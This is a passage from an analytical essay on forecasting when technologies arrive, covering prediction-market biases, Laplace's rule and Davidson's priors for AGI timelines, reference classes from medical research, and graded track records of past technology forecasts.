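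In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found a different bias in 46,282 contracts traded on the same exchange between 2021 and April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit on average. This is the favourite–longshot bias, long known from horse racing, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones.

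The unlikely outcome can be no as well as yes. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their yes contracts implies that, before fees, buyers lost about 1.4 cents on average at a price of 10 cents, roughly broke even at 50 cents, and gained about 1.3 cents at 90 cents. Selling a yes contract at 90 cents is in effect buying no for 10 cents, and the seller loses what the buyer gains, so a 10-cent no was nearly as bad a purchase as a 10-cent yes. In Bartlett and O'Hara's markets, by contrast, yes was overpriced even at mid-range prices, where the favourite–longshot bias has little effect.

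A general preference for yes would raise the probability people give to every claim that a technology will arrive. The favourite–longshot bias would raise the probability they give to claims few people expect, such as that fusion power will arrive by 2030 or that no company will sell a faster computer chip next year.

### How far betting habits carry over to technology

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the accuracy of prices at different distances from the outcome, using 292 million trades on Kalshi and a rival exchange, Polymarket. The method uses log-odds, written logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], and fits the equation

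logit(how often the event happens) = a + b × logit(price)

Accurate prices give a = 0 and b = 1. If b is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50%, so the market overrates unlikely events and underrates likely ones. The other number, a, is negative if prices lean towards yes overall and positive if they lean towards no.

On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before. If a is zero, a b of 1.32 means that events priced at 70 cents happen about 75% of the time and events priced at 10 cents only about 5% of the time. If the same pattern held for technology, prices in a market on a distant breakthrough would be too high when its arrival seemed unlikely and too low when it seemed likely. But Le found large differences between subjects, and none of the six subjects studied was technology. In entertainment, b was slightly below 1 even more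 than a month before closing.

Few technology markets exist to fill the gap, and the available market evidence does not test forecasts for dates as distant as 2040. According to the magazine Asterisk (2026), sport accounts for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. Kalshi and Polymarket have dozens of AI markets, but many of them are about which company will have the best model on a certain date, sometimes within the week. The prices that Bürgi and colleagues studied came from the last ten days before each market closed.

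The bettors and the questions are unusual too. Many people bet on celebrities for fun, and someone who expects nothing to happen has less reason to open the market. On Kalshi, "yes" nearly always means that something happens, so it is impossible to tell from the prices whether bettors like the word "yes" or expect events. The Metaculus results suggest that forecasters expect events, or are impatient, rather than that they like the word.

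The Kalshi studies therefore make a bias towards arrival plausible, but they don't show how large it is for technology. An enthusiast's audience might overrate her forecast by 5 points, or not at all. The 29-point gap between purchases and outcomes can't be used to estimate this bias, because it ignores the prices buyers paid.

### Reasons to lean towards no

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988, after finding that people choosing how to invest an imaginary inheritance favoured whichever investment the money was already in. Their finding was about choices, not beliefs about the future. A manager who dislikes retraining her staff may put off buying a new machine while fully expecting her competitors to buy it. Her preference affects her forecast only if she persuades herself that the machine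 won't work.

Expecting little to change is a separate habit, and often a sound one. About 69% of Kalshi's markets on a single person or company settled no, so someone who distrusted every yes price would have done better than the average taker. The habit fails when conditions change suddenly. According to Asterisk, a Kalshi market in December 2021 on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 COVID cases was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it settled yes. However, that market had few traders, and a single miss at 3% is weak evidence.

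When a technology has improved every year for decades, people may treat further improvement as the status quo and expect a doubter to explain why it would stop.

Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests one reason some forecasts seem too wild to believe. They found that people often judge an outcome's probability by how well it fits their picture of a person or situation. A future in which machines do most intellectual work fits badly with most people's picture of the economy, so it feels improbable before they consider any evidence about the machines.

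Detail makes a forecast less convincing if it clashes with what people believe. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, people correctly judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" to be less probable than either half alone. Similarly, an enthusiast who adds the end of disease and the end of paid work to a forecast of advanced AI may convince fewer people than a more modest forecast would.

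Unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for disbelief. People tend to judge familiar events more likely to happen than unfamiliar ones, but they also judge them more likely not to happen, because they pay more attention to both outcomes when the subject is familiar. Someone who has never thought about fusion may therefore have little confidence in a forecast that it will succeed or in a forecast that it will fail.

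It can also be reasonable to call a claim too wild, because most claims that would overturn daily life deserve a low prior. It becomes a mistake when evidence no longer changes the probability much, as happened with the bacterial theory of ulcers, or when someone judges whether a technology can be built by how much it would change. Even if a machine that could do any office job would transform the economy, the size of that transformation is not evidence about whether engineers can build the machine.

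### How to find out which pull is stronger

To compare the two pulls, researchers could give participants the same facts about a technology and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would read nothing more, one a story of how the technology arrives, one an equally detailed story of how it fails, and one both stories. Half of each group would estimate the probability that the technology arrives and the other half the probability that it doesn't, to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the wording.

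If an audience's average estimate of the probability of arrival is 20% with no story, 30% with the arrival story and 16% with the failure story, then success stories persuade that audience more than failure stories do. If both stories move the average by the same amount, arrival claims benefit only because people hear more success stories. The researchers could test the "too wild" reaction by describing a machine to one group by the tasks it can do, and to another by the same tasks and their likely effects on society. If the second description lowers the estimate, the strangeness of the effects is probably the cause.

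This experiment would show what sways people, but not whether they end up too hopeful or too doubtful. That requires a record of the same audience's forecasts for many technologies whose deadlines have passed. If the forecasts averaged 25% and only 15% of the technologies arrived by their deadlines, the audience leaned towards yes overall, whereas if 40% arrived, it leaned towards no. With enough forecasts, Le's equation could separate a general preference for one side, measured by a, from a habit of staying too close to 50%, measured by b.

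The direction of the bias may differ between audiences. On Kalshi, traders who accept existing offers lean towards yes on questions about celebrities, while some forecasters have underestimated AI. Engineers, investors and voters would each need to be tested separately. Each test would need questions from unrelated fields, because a hundred forecasts that all depend on cheaper batteries could fail for the same reason.

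## Base rates for events that have never happened

We can measure which way an audience leans without knowing what probability it should have started from. In the earlier example, the 20% prior for fusion came from an invented count of other energy technologies, because fusion has never been a working source of power. Someone who counted only a technology's own past successes would give it a zero chance every year until it worked.

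### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the reverse of this problem. He asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. It has risen on 100% of those days, but if there have been only three, that would hardly justify certainty.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and began by taking every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally likely. For a new technology, a trial can be a year of research, and success is the technology's arrival. For a given p, the chance of m failures in a row is (1 − p)^m. Averaging over all values of p gives

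∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m dp = 1/(m + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of m + k failures in a row is 1/(m + k + 1). So once m years have failed, the chance that the next k years fail too is (m + 1)/(m + k + 1), and the chance of success in that time is

P(success within k years) = k/(m + k + 1)

For the next year alone, this comes to 1/(m + 2). A forecaster gets the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then calculating the proportion of successes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls these additions virtual trials in its guide *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022).

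People usually date AI research from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2021 the field had gone 65 years without producing AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 15/(65 + 15 + 1), or about 19%, of AGI arriving in the following 15 years.

That figure is too high, because the rule starts from absurd odds. Before any failures are observed, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The researchers at Dartmouth knew almost nothing about how to build AGI, but they knew that ambitious projects rarely succeed in a year. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

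### A lower starting point

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% chance of immediate success with a much smaller one, based on how long comparable projects have taken. It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

Call the first-year chance f. After m failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + m). The chance that k further years all fail is a product of k fractions, each of which partly cancels the one before, leaving (1/f − 1 + m)/(1/f − 1 + m + k). The chance of success within k years is therefore

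P(success within k years) = k/(1/f − 1 + m + k)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred a value of about 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success in the first century of work and an even chance in the first 299 years. With that value, the chance of success in the 15 years after the end of 2021 is 15/(299 + 65 + 15), or about 4%.

The table applies the formula at three moments, assuming that nothing meets the definition of AGI by the end of 2026.

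| First-year chance | AGI within 15 years, judged in 1956 | Judged at the end of 2021 | Judged at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 19% | 17% |
| 1/50 | 23% | 12% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 13% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Decades of failed attempts to build AGI, which doubters often cite as evidence that it is unlikely to come soon, count heavily only against a forecaster who started out very hopeful. For one who began with a 1/300 chance per year, 65 years of failure take less than a percentage point off the 15-year forecast. A doubter whose 15-year forecast is 1% must therefore defend the belief that AGI would have looked extremely hard in 1956, since nearly all of her doubt must come from it.

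The calculation for 2026 leaves out the enormous improvement in AI capabilities since 2021. Davidson excluded such evidence on purpose because he wanted a prior that he could adjust using other evidence. In 2021 he thought evidence about capabilities would lower the forecast for the next few years, since the best systems were far from AGI, but it may now raise the forecast.

The formula also includes an assumption about how quickly failures lower the forecast, which is set by the number of virtual successes. With one virtual success, as here, 100 failures cut a yearly chance of 1/100 to 1/200. With half a virtual success they would cut it to 1/300, and with ten only to 1/110. Davidson favoured values between a half and one, and found that the choice barely matters when the first-year chance is 1/300 or lower.

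### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI offers more chance of success than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done as one trial. He took the average growth of American research, 4.3% a year, as typical, and estimated from counts of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. Growth of 11% gives about two and a half times as many trials a year as growth of 4.3%.

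The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 would count as about 40. With f = 1/300, the formula gives a probability of 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, roughly double the 4.2% from counting calendar years. The extra past effort is more evidence that AGI is hard, but the extra future effort outweighs it. The result depends on the growth rate treated as typical, however. When Davidson used 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the probability was only 5.1%.

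He also counted 1% increases in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. To compare computation with research, he relied on an OpenAI study of an image-recognition test. Over seven years, total research effort roughly doubled, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or between five and six halvings. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7% if the largest project that year spent $100 million on computation, and at 13% if it spent $100 billion. After adding estimates based on the brain and on evolution, some of which start the count much later than 1956, he settled on a 15% chance.

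An earlier starting date makes less difference if ancient years, which saw little technical progress, count for less than modern ones. If we start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people were already trying to automate work, and count every year equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 0.2%. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 equaled between 139 and 220 modern ones, and a first-year chance of 1/300 still gave about a 3% chance of AGI by 2036.

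Tom Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 gave a starting weight of 30% each to models based on calendar years, researchers and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimates for later dates were 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

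These figures look more precise than they are. Davidson set the weights by intuition and called his arguments for the first-year chance "fairly weak". A commenter on the copy of Epoch AI's guide on the discussion site LessWrong called the method useless because research has no clear-cut first trial that could be used to estimate the chance of success in later ones. This is a fair objection to treating each year as a separate attempt, but it weakens the numbers less, because the formula can also be read as a way of spreading probability over a very wide range of dates.

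A more serious problem is that one goal may require several separate breakthroughs. If AGI needs three, none of which has happened, and each has a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson did this calculation too, but pointed out that it treats the breakthroughs as independent. In practice, progress on one would probably help with the others.

### Karnofsky's case for a light burden

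Karnofsky used these results in 2021 to argue that forecasts of transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, do not need extraordinary support. He gave it a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He then looked for priors that would make such numbers seem much too high.

One way to set a prior is to count centuries. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most important, the prior probability that this one is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky put the chance at 15–30%. He argued against treating centuries alike, because the world economy has grown more in the last two than in all earlier ones combined. If there is a 10% chance that people will found a lasting galaxy-wide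 civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important.

By his own account, that still leaves a gap of about a hundredfold. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, which is a heavy burden. Karnofsky also complained that such reasoning would mislead people who really do live in the most important century. It would, but a prior of 1 in 1,000 should be misleading in one case out of a thousand. The better reply is that transformative AI could arrive in a century that isn't the most important one, because something bigger may come later. The low prior is therefore a reason to doubt that this century is the most important, but it gives little reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive in it.

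To account for the effort made so far, Karnofsky relied on Davidson's results, which he described as lower than his own probabilities "but not much lower". That is true for 2036, where moving from Davidson's 8% to Karnofsky's 10% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. But moving from 13% to 50% for 2060 takes a ratio of nearly 7, and moving from 20% to two-thirds for 2100 takes a ratio of 8. Those ratios are substantial, slightly larger than the factor of six for a working prototype in the earlier example. Karnofsky also disclosed that both works came from the same organisation, so their rough agreement is weaker support than if outsiders had reached it independently.

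The other prior concerns economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and the AI that Karnofsky had in mind might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If such a change were near, growth should perhaps be speeding up already, but in the richest countries it was stagnating. Karnofsky answered that growth accelerated over most of human history, and that extending one model of the long-run trend implies explosive growth sometime between 2043 and 2065.

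The model does not fit the industrial revolution well, and economists dispute whether growth accelerated smoothly or moved through a few distinct periods. People in rich countries also have fewer children, which could hold growth back unless machines replace workers. Karnofsky accepted much of this and treated the model as a reason to take explosive growth seriously, not as a forecast. He said the argument from steady growth made him especially sceptical of dates as early as 2036.

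Estimates from Laplace's rule depend heavily on how much history a forecaster counts. Counting 200 years without explosive growth gives a 28% chance of it between 2022 and 2100, while counting 10,000 years, back to the beginnings of civilisation, gives 0.8%. Yet Karnofsky finds an explosion plausible because growth accelerated over those same 10,000 years. A long history can therefore support either side, depending on whether forecasters count the years without explosive growth or extend the trend.

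Karnofsky also rejected the argument that AI has been overhyped before. That argument has to be judged on the record of past forecasts. His essay gives good reasons not to dismiss transformative AI out of hand, but it does not show that the burden of proof is light for every claim he defends. The evidence these claims need ranges from almost none to a likelihood ratio in the hundreds.

### Classes that disagree

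Every event belongs to many classes, and the classes have different base rates. Choosing among them is difficult, and philosophers call this the reference class problem. AGI is a technology that a scientific field is trying to build, a development that would transform work, and, more loosely, a hard intellectual problem. Davidson used each of these descriptions to estimate a first-year chance or set a limit on it. The last column below shows the formula's results for his figures.

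| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI within 15 years of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 11% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

The figures for ambitious technologies rest partly on 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list omits fields that never reached their goals, Davidson also gave a more cautious figure of 1/300. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considered them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He had only about two cases of developments that transformed society.

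Medical research offers a much less hopeful reference class. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, found 101 articles published in six leading journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention, and checked what had become of each promise by October 2002. The table shows that the success rate depends on what counts as arrival. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to raise a similar finding from its base rate to an even chance.

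| Meaning of "arrival" | Findings out of 101 | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial in people | 27 | 2.7 |
| A randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 | 4.3 |
| A licence for clinical use | 5 | 19 |
| Extensive use | 1 | 100 |

An enthusiast's claim that a quarter of promising discoveries "make it" and a doubter's claim that one in a hundred does may describe the same 101 articles. If neither defines "make it", the burden of proof on the next discovery can change from a factor of 3 to a factor of 100 without anyone noticing.

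Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, looked at 281 therapies first studied in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial, and 5% regulatory approval. Researchers who cite the 5% figure still disagree about the value of animal experiments. *The 5% Problem*, an article from July 2026, describes some who defend the experiments as indispensable in certain fields and others who take the figure as proof that the method is exhausted.

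*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies that tested treatments for sudden injuries on small animals. One study in five led to a human trial. Of 83 drugs with known outcomes in people, three (3.6%) were new drugs that won approval for the injury in question. The share rises to 8% if we add four approvals with complications, such as a drug that followed an earlier one of the same type, and to 43% if we add the 29 drugs that regulators approved for some other purpose as well. All 83 came from the studies that had led to human trials, so the success rate for everything tested on animals must be lower.

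Each of these medical rates describes a single route to a goal, so they can't be applied directly to AGI or fusion power. When a promising stroke drug fails, other researchers go on looking for a stroke treatment. Suppose 20 companies each try a different fusion reactor design, and each has a 5% chance of success. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure would be lower because the designs share some risks, such as a shortage of a material they all need. Even so, the claim that a particular reactor will work by 2040 should be compared with the laboratory findings, and the claim that some reactor will work by then with the long-term aims of whole fields. A doubter who quotes the 5% against the second claim greatly understates its chances, and an enthusiast who quotes the successes of whole fields in support of one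 company's design overstates that design's chances.

### Choosing and averaging classes

A common rule is to use the narrowest class for which good data exist. This makes sense when the narrower class differs in a way that matters. In the study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, findings moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast when one of the authors worked in industry, so a forecaster who knows where the authors work should use that fact. In the same study, ideas with no published human study after 10 to 12 years seldom got one later. For a 15-year-old idea with no published human study, the overall rate of 27% would be far too high.

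But the narrower the class, the fewer cases it contains. Ineichen and colleagues found approval rates of 20% for cancer therapies and 1% for diseases of the circulatory system. The cancer figure is based on only three approvals among 15 therapies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 45%. A forecaster who can keep narrowing the class can also stop when she reaches a rate she likes.

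Davidson recommended instead listing several relevant classes, working out what each implies, and averaging the results, weighted by relevance. He added that the weights must change as evidence comes in. In his example, a coin toss has secretly decided whether a button makes a popping sound on 80% of presses or on 1%. If the first press is silent, the chance that the button is the noisy kind falls from 50% to about 17%, and anyone who keeps giving the two possibilities equal weight will make inconsistent predictions.

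A forecaster who in 1956 gave equal weight to a 1/100 and a 1/1000 chance of AGI in the first year should have shifted those weights to 39% and 61% by the end of 2020, because the years without AGI were less likely under the 1/100 estimate. Her forecast of AGI by 2036 would then be 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if she had kept the weights equal.

Averaging prevents a single class from deciding the result, but the choice of classes can still skew it. Two classes that give 11% and 0.5% average to about 6%. If a doubter splits the 0.5% class into two that overlap almost completely and gives all three equal weight, the average drops to 4% without any new evidence. Classes that share most of their cases should therefore share a single weight. Fixing the list before working out the rates also helps, as does reporting the lowest and highest results along with the average, so that readers can see how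 much the estimate depends on the choice of classes.

Davidson proposed a check that does not depend on finding the right reference class. The forecaster applies the same method to other technologies and adds up the results. Suppose scientists are working on ten technologies, including AGI, that would each transform society, and a forecaster gives each a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She then expects two such transformations per decade, far more than history suggests. If she wants to keep the 20% for AGI, she has to explain how it differs from the other nine. The check also works against excessive doubt. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for each of the ten implies about one transformation every thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with the last three centuries.

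## How past predictions of arrival and non-arrival turned out

A base rate shows how often technologies arrive, regardless of what anyone predicted. Past predictions can show how far a forecast should shift an estimate from that base rate. Researchers have graded more than a thousand old forecasts, most of which predicted that a technology would arrive. The surviving record of predictions that a technology would not arrive consists mainly of a handful of famous mistakes by eminent scientists.

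### Four sets of grades

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on a project for the US Department of Defense that checked forecasts from many sources. Mullins, one of those colleagues, later applied the same method to forecasts of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), written for Open Philanthropy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, provides a fourth set of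 grades.

| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | The panel's average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts, 128 of them about technology | The same rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
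| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology, mostly for 2020 | A working system existed in some developed country, with partial credit | 76% |

Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as "close" if its error was no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was close if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. An event that happened in 1995 counted as a miss, just like one that never happened, so a miss does not always support the skeptics.

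Albright's experts rated predictions on a five-point scale, from remarkable ones that had come true to ones that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. According to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the results for Open Philanthropy, the predictions rated best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Among the worst were human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

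Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the items, so getting 45 out of 100 right was a poor result, though it would have been respectable for a list of long shots. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker and decides that they probably did not. Kahn and Wiener published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (probabilities of 17% to 83%), so they must have put the first 100 above 83%.

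If the forecasters gave each item a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.45, where lower is better. A doubter who gave each item a 10% chance would have scored 0.37, and anyone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items, so it is hard to tell how obvious or surprising the items seemed at the time.

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than forecasts about other fields. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, and half or fewer in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but could not tell why from their data. In Kott and Perconti's sample, statements about gathering and handling information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for statements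 about weapons, armour and vehicles.

Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 had a trend to extend because computers were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper. If he is right, a measured trend is a good reason to ask for less further evidence from someone who predicts arrival, but a weaker reason when the forecast goes beyond what the trend measures. The steady fall in the cost of computing made it easy to foresee computers in every office, but it was much less useful for predicting when a computer would understand a novel.

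### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Mullins found the same in her longer-range sample. This seems to contradict the common belief that technology forecasters are too optimistic about dates.

An event that never happened has no date, so its forecast has no timing error to measure. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical tests, 236 concerned events that had happened by the time she checked. If half of those events came earlier than forecast and half came later, then 118 came early and 305 came late or had not come at all. Citing the even split as proof that forecasters are unbiased therefore leaves out 187 forecasts, most of which predicted the event too early.

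The true imbalance is probably smaller than 305 to 118. Some of Mullins's forecasts were about conditions, such as whether most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000, and forecasts like that can't come true late. Less than a third of her sample was about technology. Even so, the difference between happening eventually and happening on time was large. About 56% of the events had happened by the time of the check, but only 36% had happened close to the predicted year.

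The essay *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression, based on wide reading rather than a survey. Its author thinks futurists have judged fairly well what would become technically possible but have often expected it too soon, while educated opinion in general has greatly underestimated what would become possible. On this evidence, a forecast of "fusion power by 2040" is more trustworthy about fusion power than about the date.

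Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen, and that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, are best at predicting when. Mullins's data do not support the conclusion about experts. Only 19 of her 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 that extended a numerical trend (67%). However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute, so the low rate may reflect that report rather than experts generally.

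Some of the "misses" in that report were also odd. It predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, though the bazooka, introduced in 1942, fits that description. The researchers who checked such forecasts suspected that they themselves had misunderstood the predictions.

Mullins concludes that every forecasting method does better than an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. This is true of the sample as a whole, but the expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time. Her test did not show that experts did worse than guessing, but that is not evidence that they did better.

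The studies also disagree on how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found a sharp drop after ten years. Mullins found almost no difference between forecasts for ten years ahead (34% right), for 11 to 20 years (33%) and for longer periods (36%). Her rule for counting a forecast as right partly explains this, because it lets a ten-year forecast miss by three years and a 30-year forecast miss by nine. A forecaster who is right equally often at both distances is therefore much less precise, in calendar years, at the longer one.

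### Why graders reach such different scores

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster technological progress, with an accuracy of 86%. Diamandis counted 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed the list Diamandis had cited and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

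Luu set out to grade every well-known futurist on Wikipedia's list whose predictions were old enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, including Alvin Toffler, wrote too vaguely for Luu to score. Luu found that the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject and seldom examined their past errors.

Much of the gap between 86% and 7% comes from how literally a grader reads a prediction. Luu objects to what he calls "rounding up" and shows that Kurzweil also does it in his forecasts. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he expected the same turning point by 2029, 18 years later than he had first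 predicted.

Some reviewers have graded past predictions more gently. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) looked at three science fiction writers who had made detailed predictions, often 50 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, Arthur C. Clarke did about as well, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky called this record fine, partly because the writers had put less work into their predictions than people now put into forecasts about AI. He also rated Kurzweil somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre", according to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply whose author would grade track records quite differently from Luu.

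Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than 50 years. The graders marked this prediction wrong, but a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected. The grade depends on what "space travel" means, which Heinlein did not define. He was right if it means one person in orbit, which happened in 1961, but wrong if it means ordinary people travelling in space.

Kott and Perconti's 76% score depends on several generous choices. They took their 81 statements from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer, and left out statements too vague to assess. When a source said that a weapon might exist if research went well, they rewrote this to say that it would exist. Ten army scientists then judged the statements. A technology counted as available if it had passed its tests, if someone offered it for sale, or if any force used it experimentally, and the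 scoring did not penalise early arrival. Counting every statement that was at least half true raises the score to 81%. Counting every statement that pointed towards a line of research that is still promising raises it to 89%. Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the result for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* as 76% or better, depending on the definition.

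Some forecasts also can't be graded because nobody can establish whether they came true. Mullins could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to check. An earlier, larger round of the Defense Department project verified 1,055 of 2,092, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Proof that something happened is often easier to find than proof that it never did, so the unverified forecasts may include a higher share of failures than the verified ones. If so, the published success rates are too high.

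A hit rate also doesn't reflect how difficult the predictions were. Luu gave a perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions and makes very cautious ones of his own. Someone could get the same score by predicting each day that no fusion power station will open that day. To compare Caplan with Kurzweil fairly, a grader would need to know what probability an informed person would have given each prediction in advance, and hardly any of these old forecasts come with that estimate.

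### The missing record of the doubters

Checking whether a predicted technology arrived also tests the opposite prediction. Someone who had denied that any of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would happen would have been right in about 55 cases. But Kahn and Wiener picked those innovations because they expected them to happen. Real doubters choose their own targets, such as perpetual motion machines or a competitor's product, so the results for this list don't measure how often they are right.

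The data contain almost no real denials. Mullins would have counted a forecast as a prediction of non-arrival if it called an event improbable or gave it a chance of 40% or less, but she found none in her dataset. Organisations that publish long-range forecasts list what they expect to see, and few readers would want a list of things that won't happen.

Kott and Perconti's 81 statements include at least five predictions that a technology would not arrive, all from a book that the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon published in 2000. He predicted, for instance, that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020. Other writers in the sample predicted an airborne laser that could shoot down aircraft, and an electromagnetic gun on a gunship. A fair comparison needs opposing predictions like these, but Kott and Perconti report accuracy by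 type of technology, not by whether a prediction was of arrival or non-arrival. They also mention a 1981 study in which forecasters expected nine developments in mental health care to occur and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved right. That total does not show how the five errors were split between the two kinds of forecast, and 18 forecasts would be too few to establish which kind was more accurate anyway.

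*A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) comes closest to a scorecard for predictions of both arrival and non-arrival. It reviews O'Hanlon's earlier book, in which he sorted 29 military technologies in 2000 by how much he expected them to improve over 20 years. "Moderate" meant a gain of a few per cent to a few tens of per cent, "high" meant perhaps 50–100%, and "revolutionary" meant that the technology would do important things that nobody could yet attempt. In the 2018 review, O'Hanlon revised these ratings based on what had happened since.

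| Forecast in 2000 | Number | Rating unchanged | Too hopeful | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

He wrote the book to dispute a fashionable claim that most military technology was about to change as fast as computers, and he was right that it would not. When he expected large but not revolutionary progress, he was usually too optimistic.

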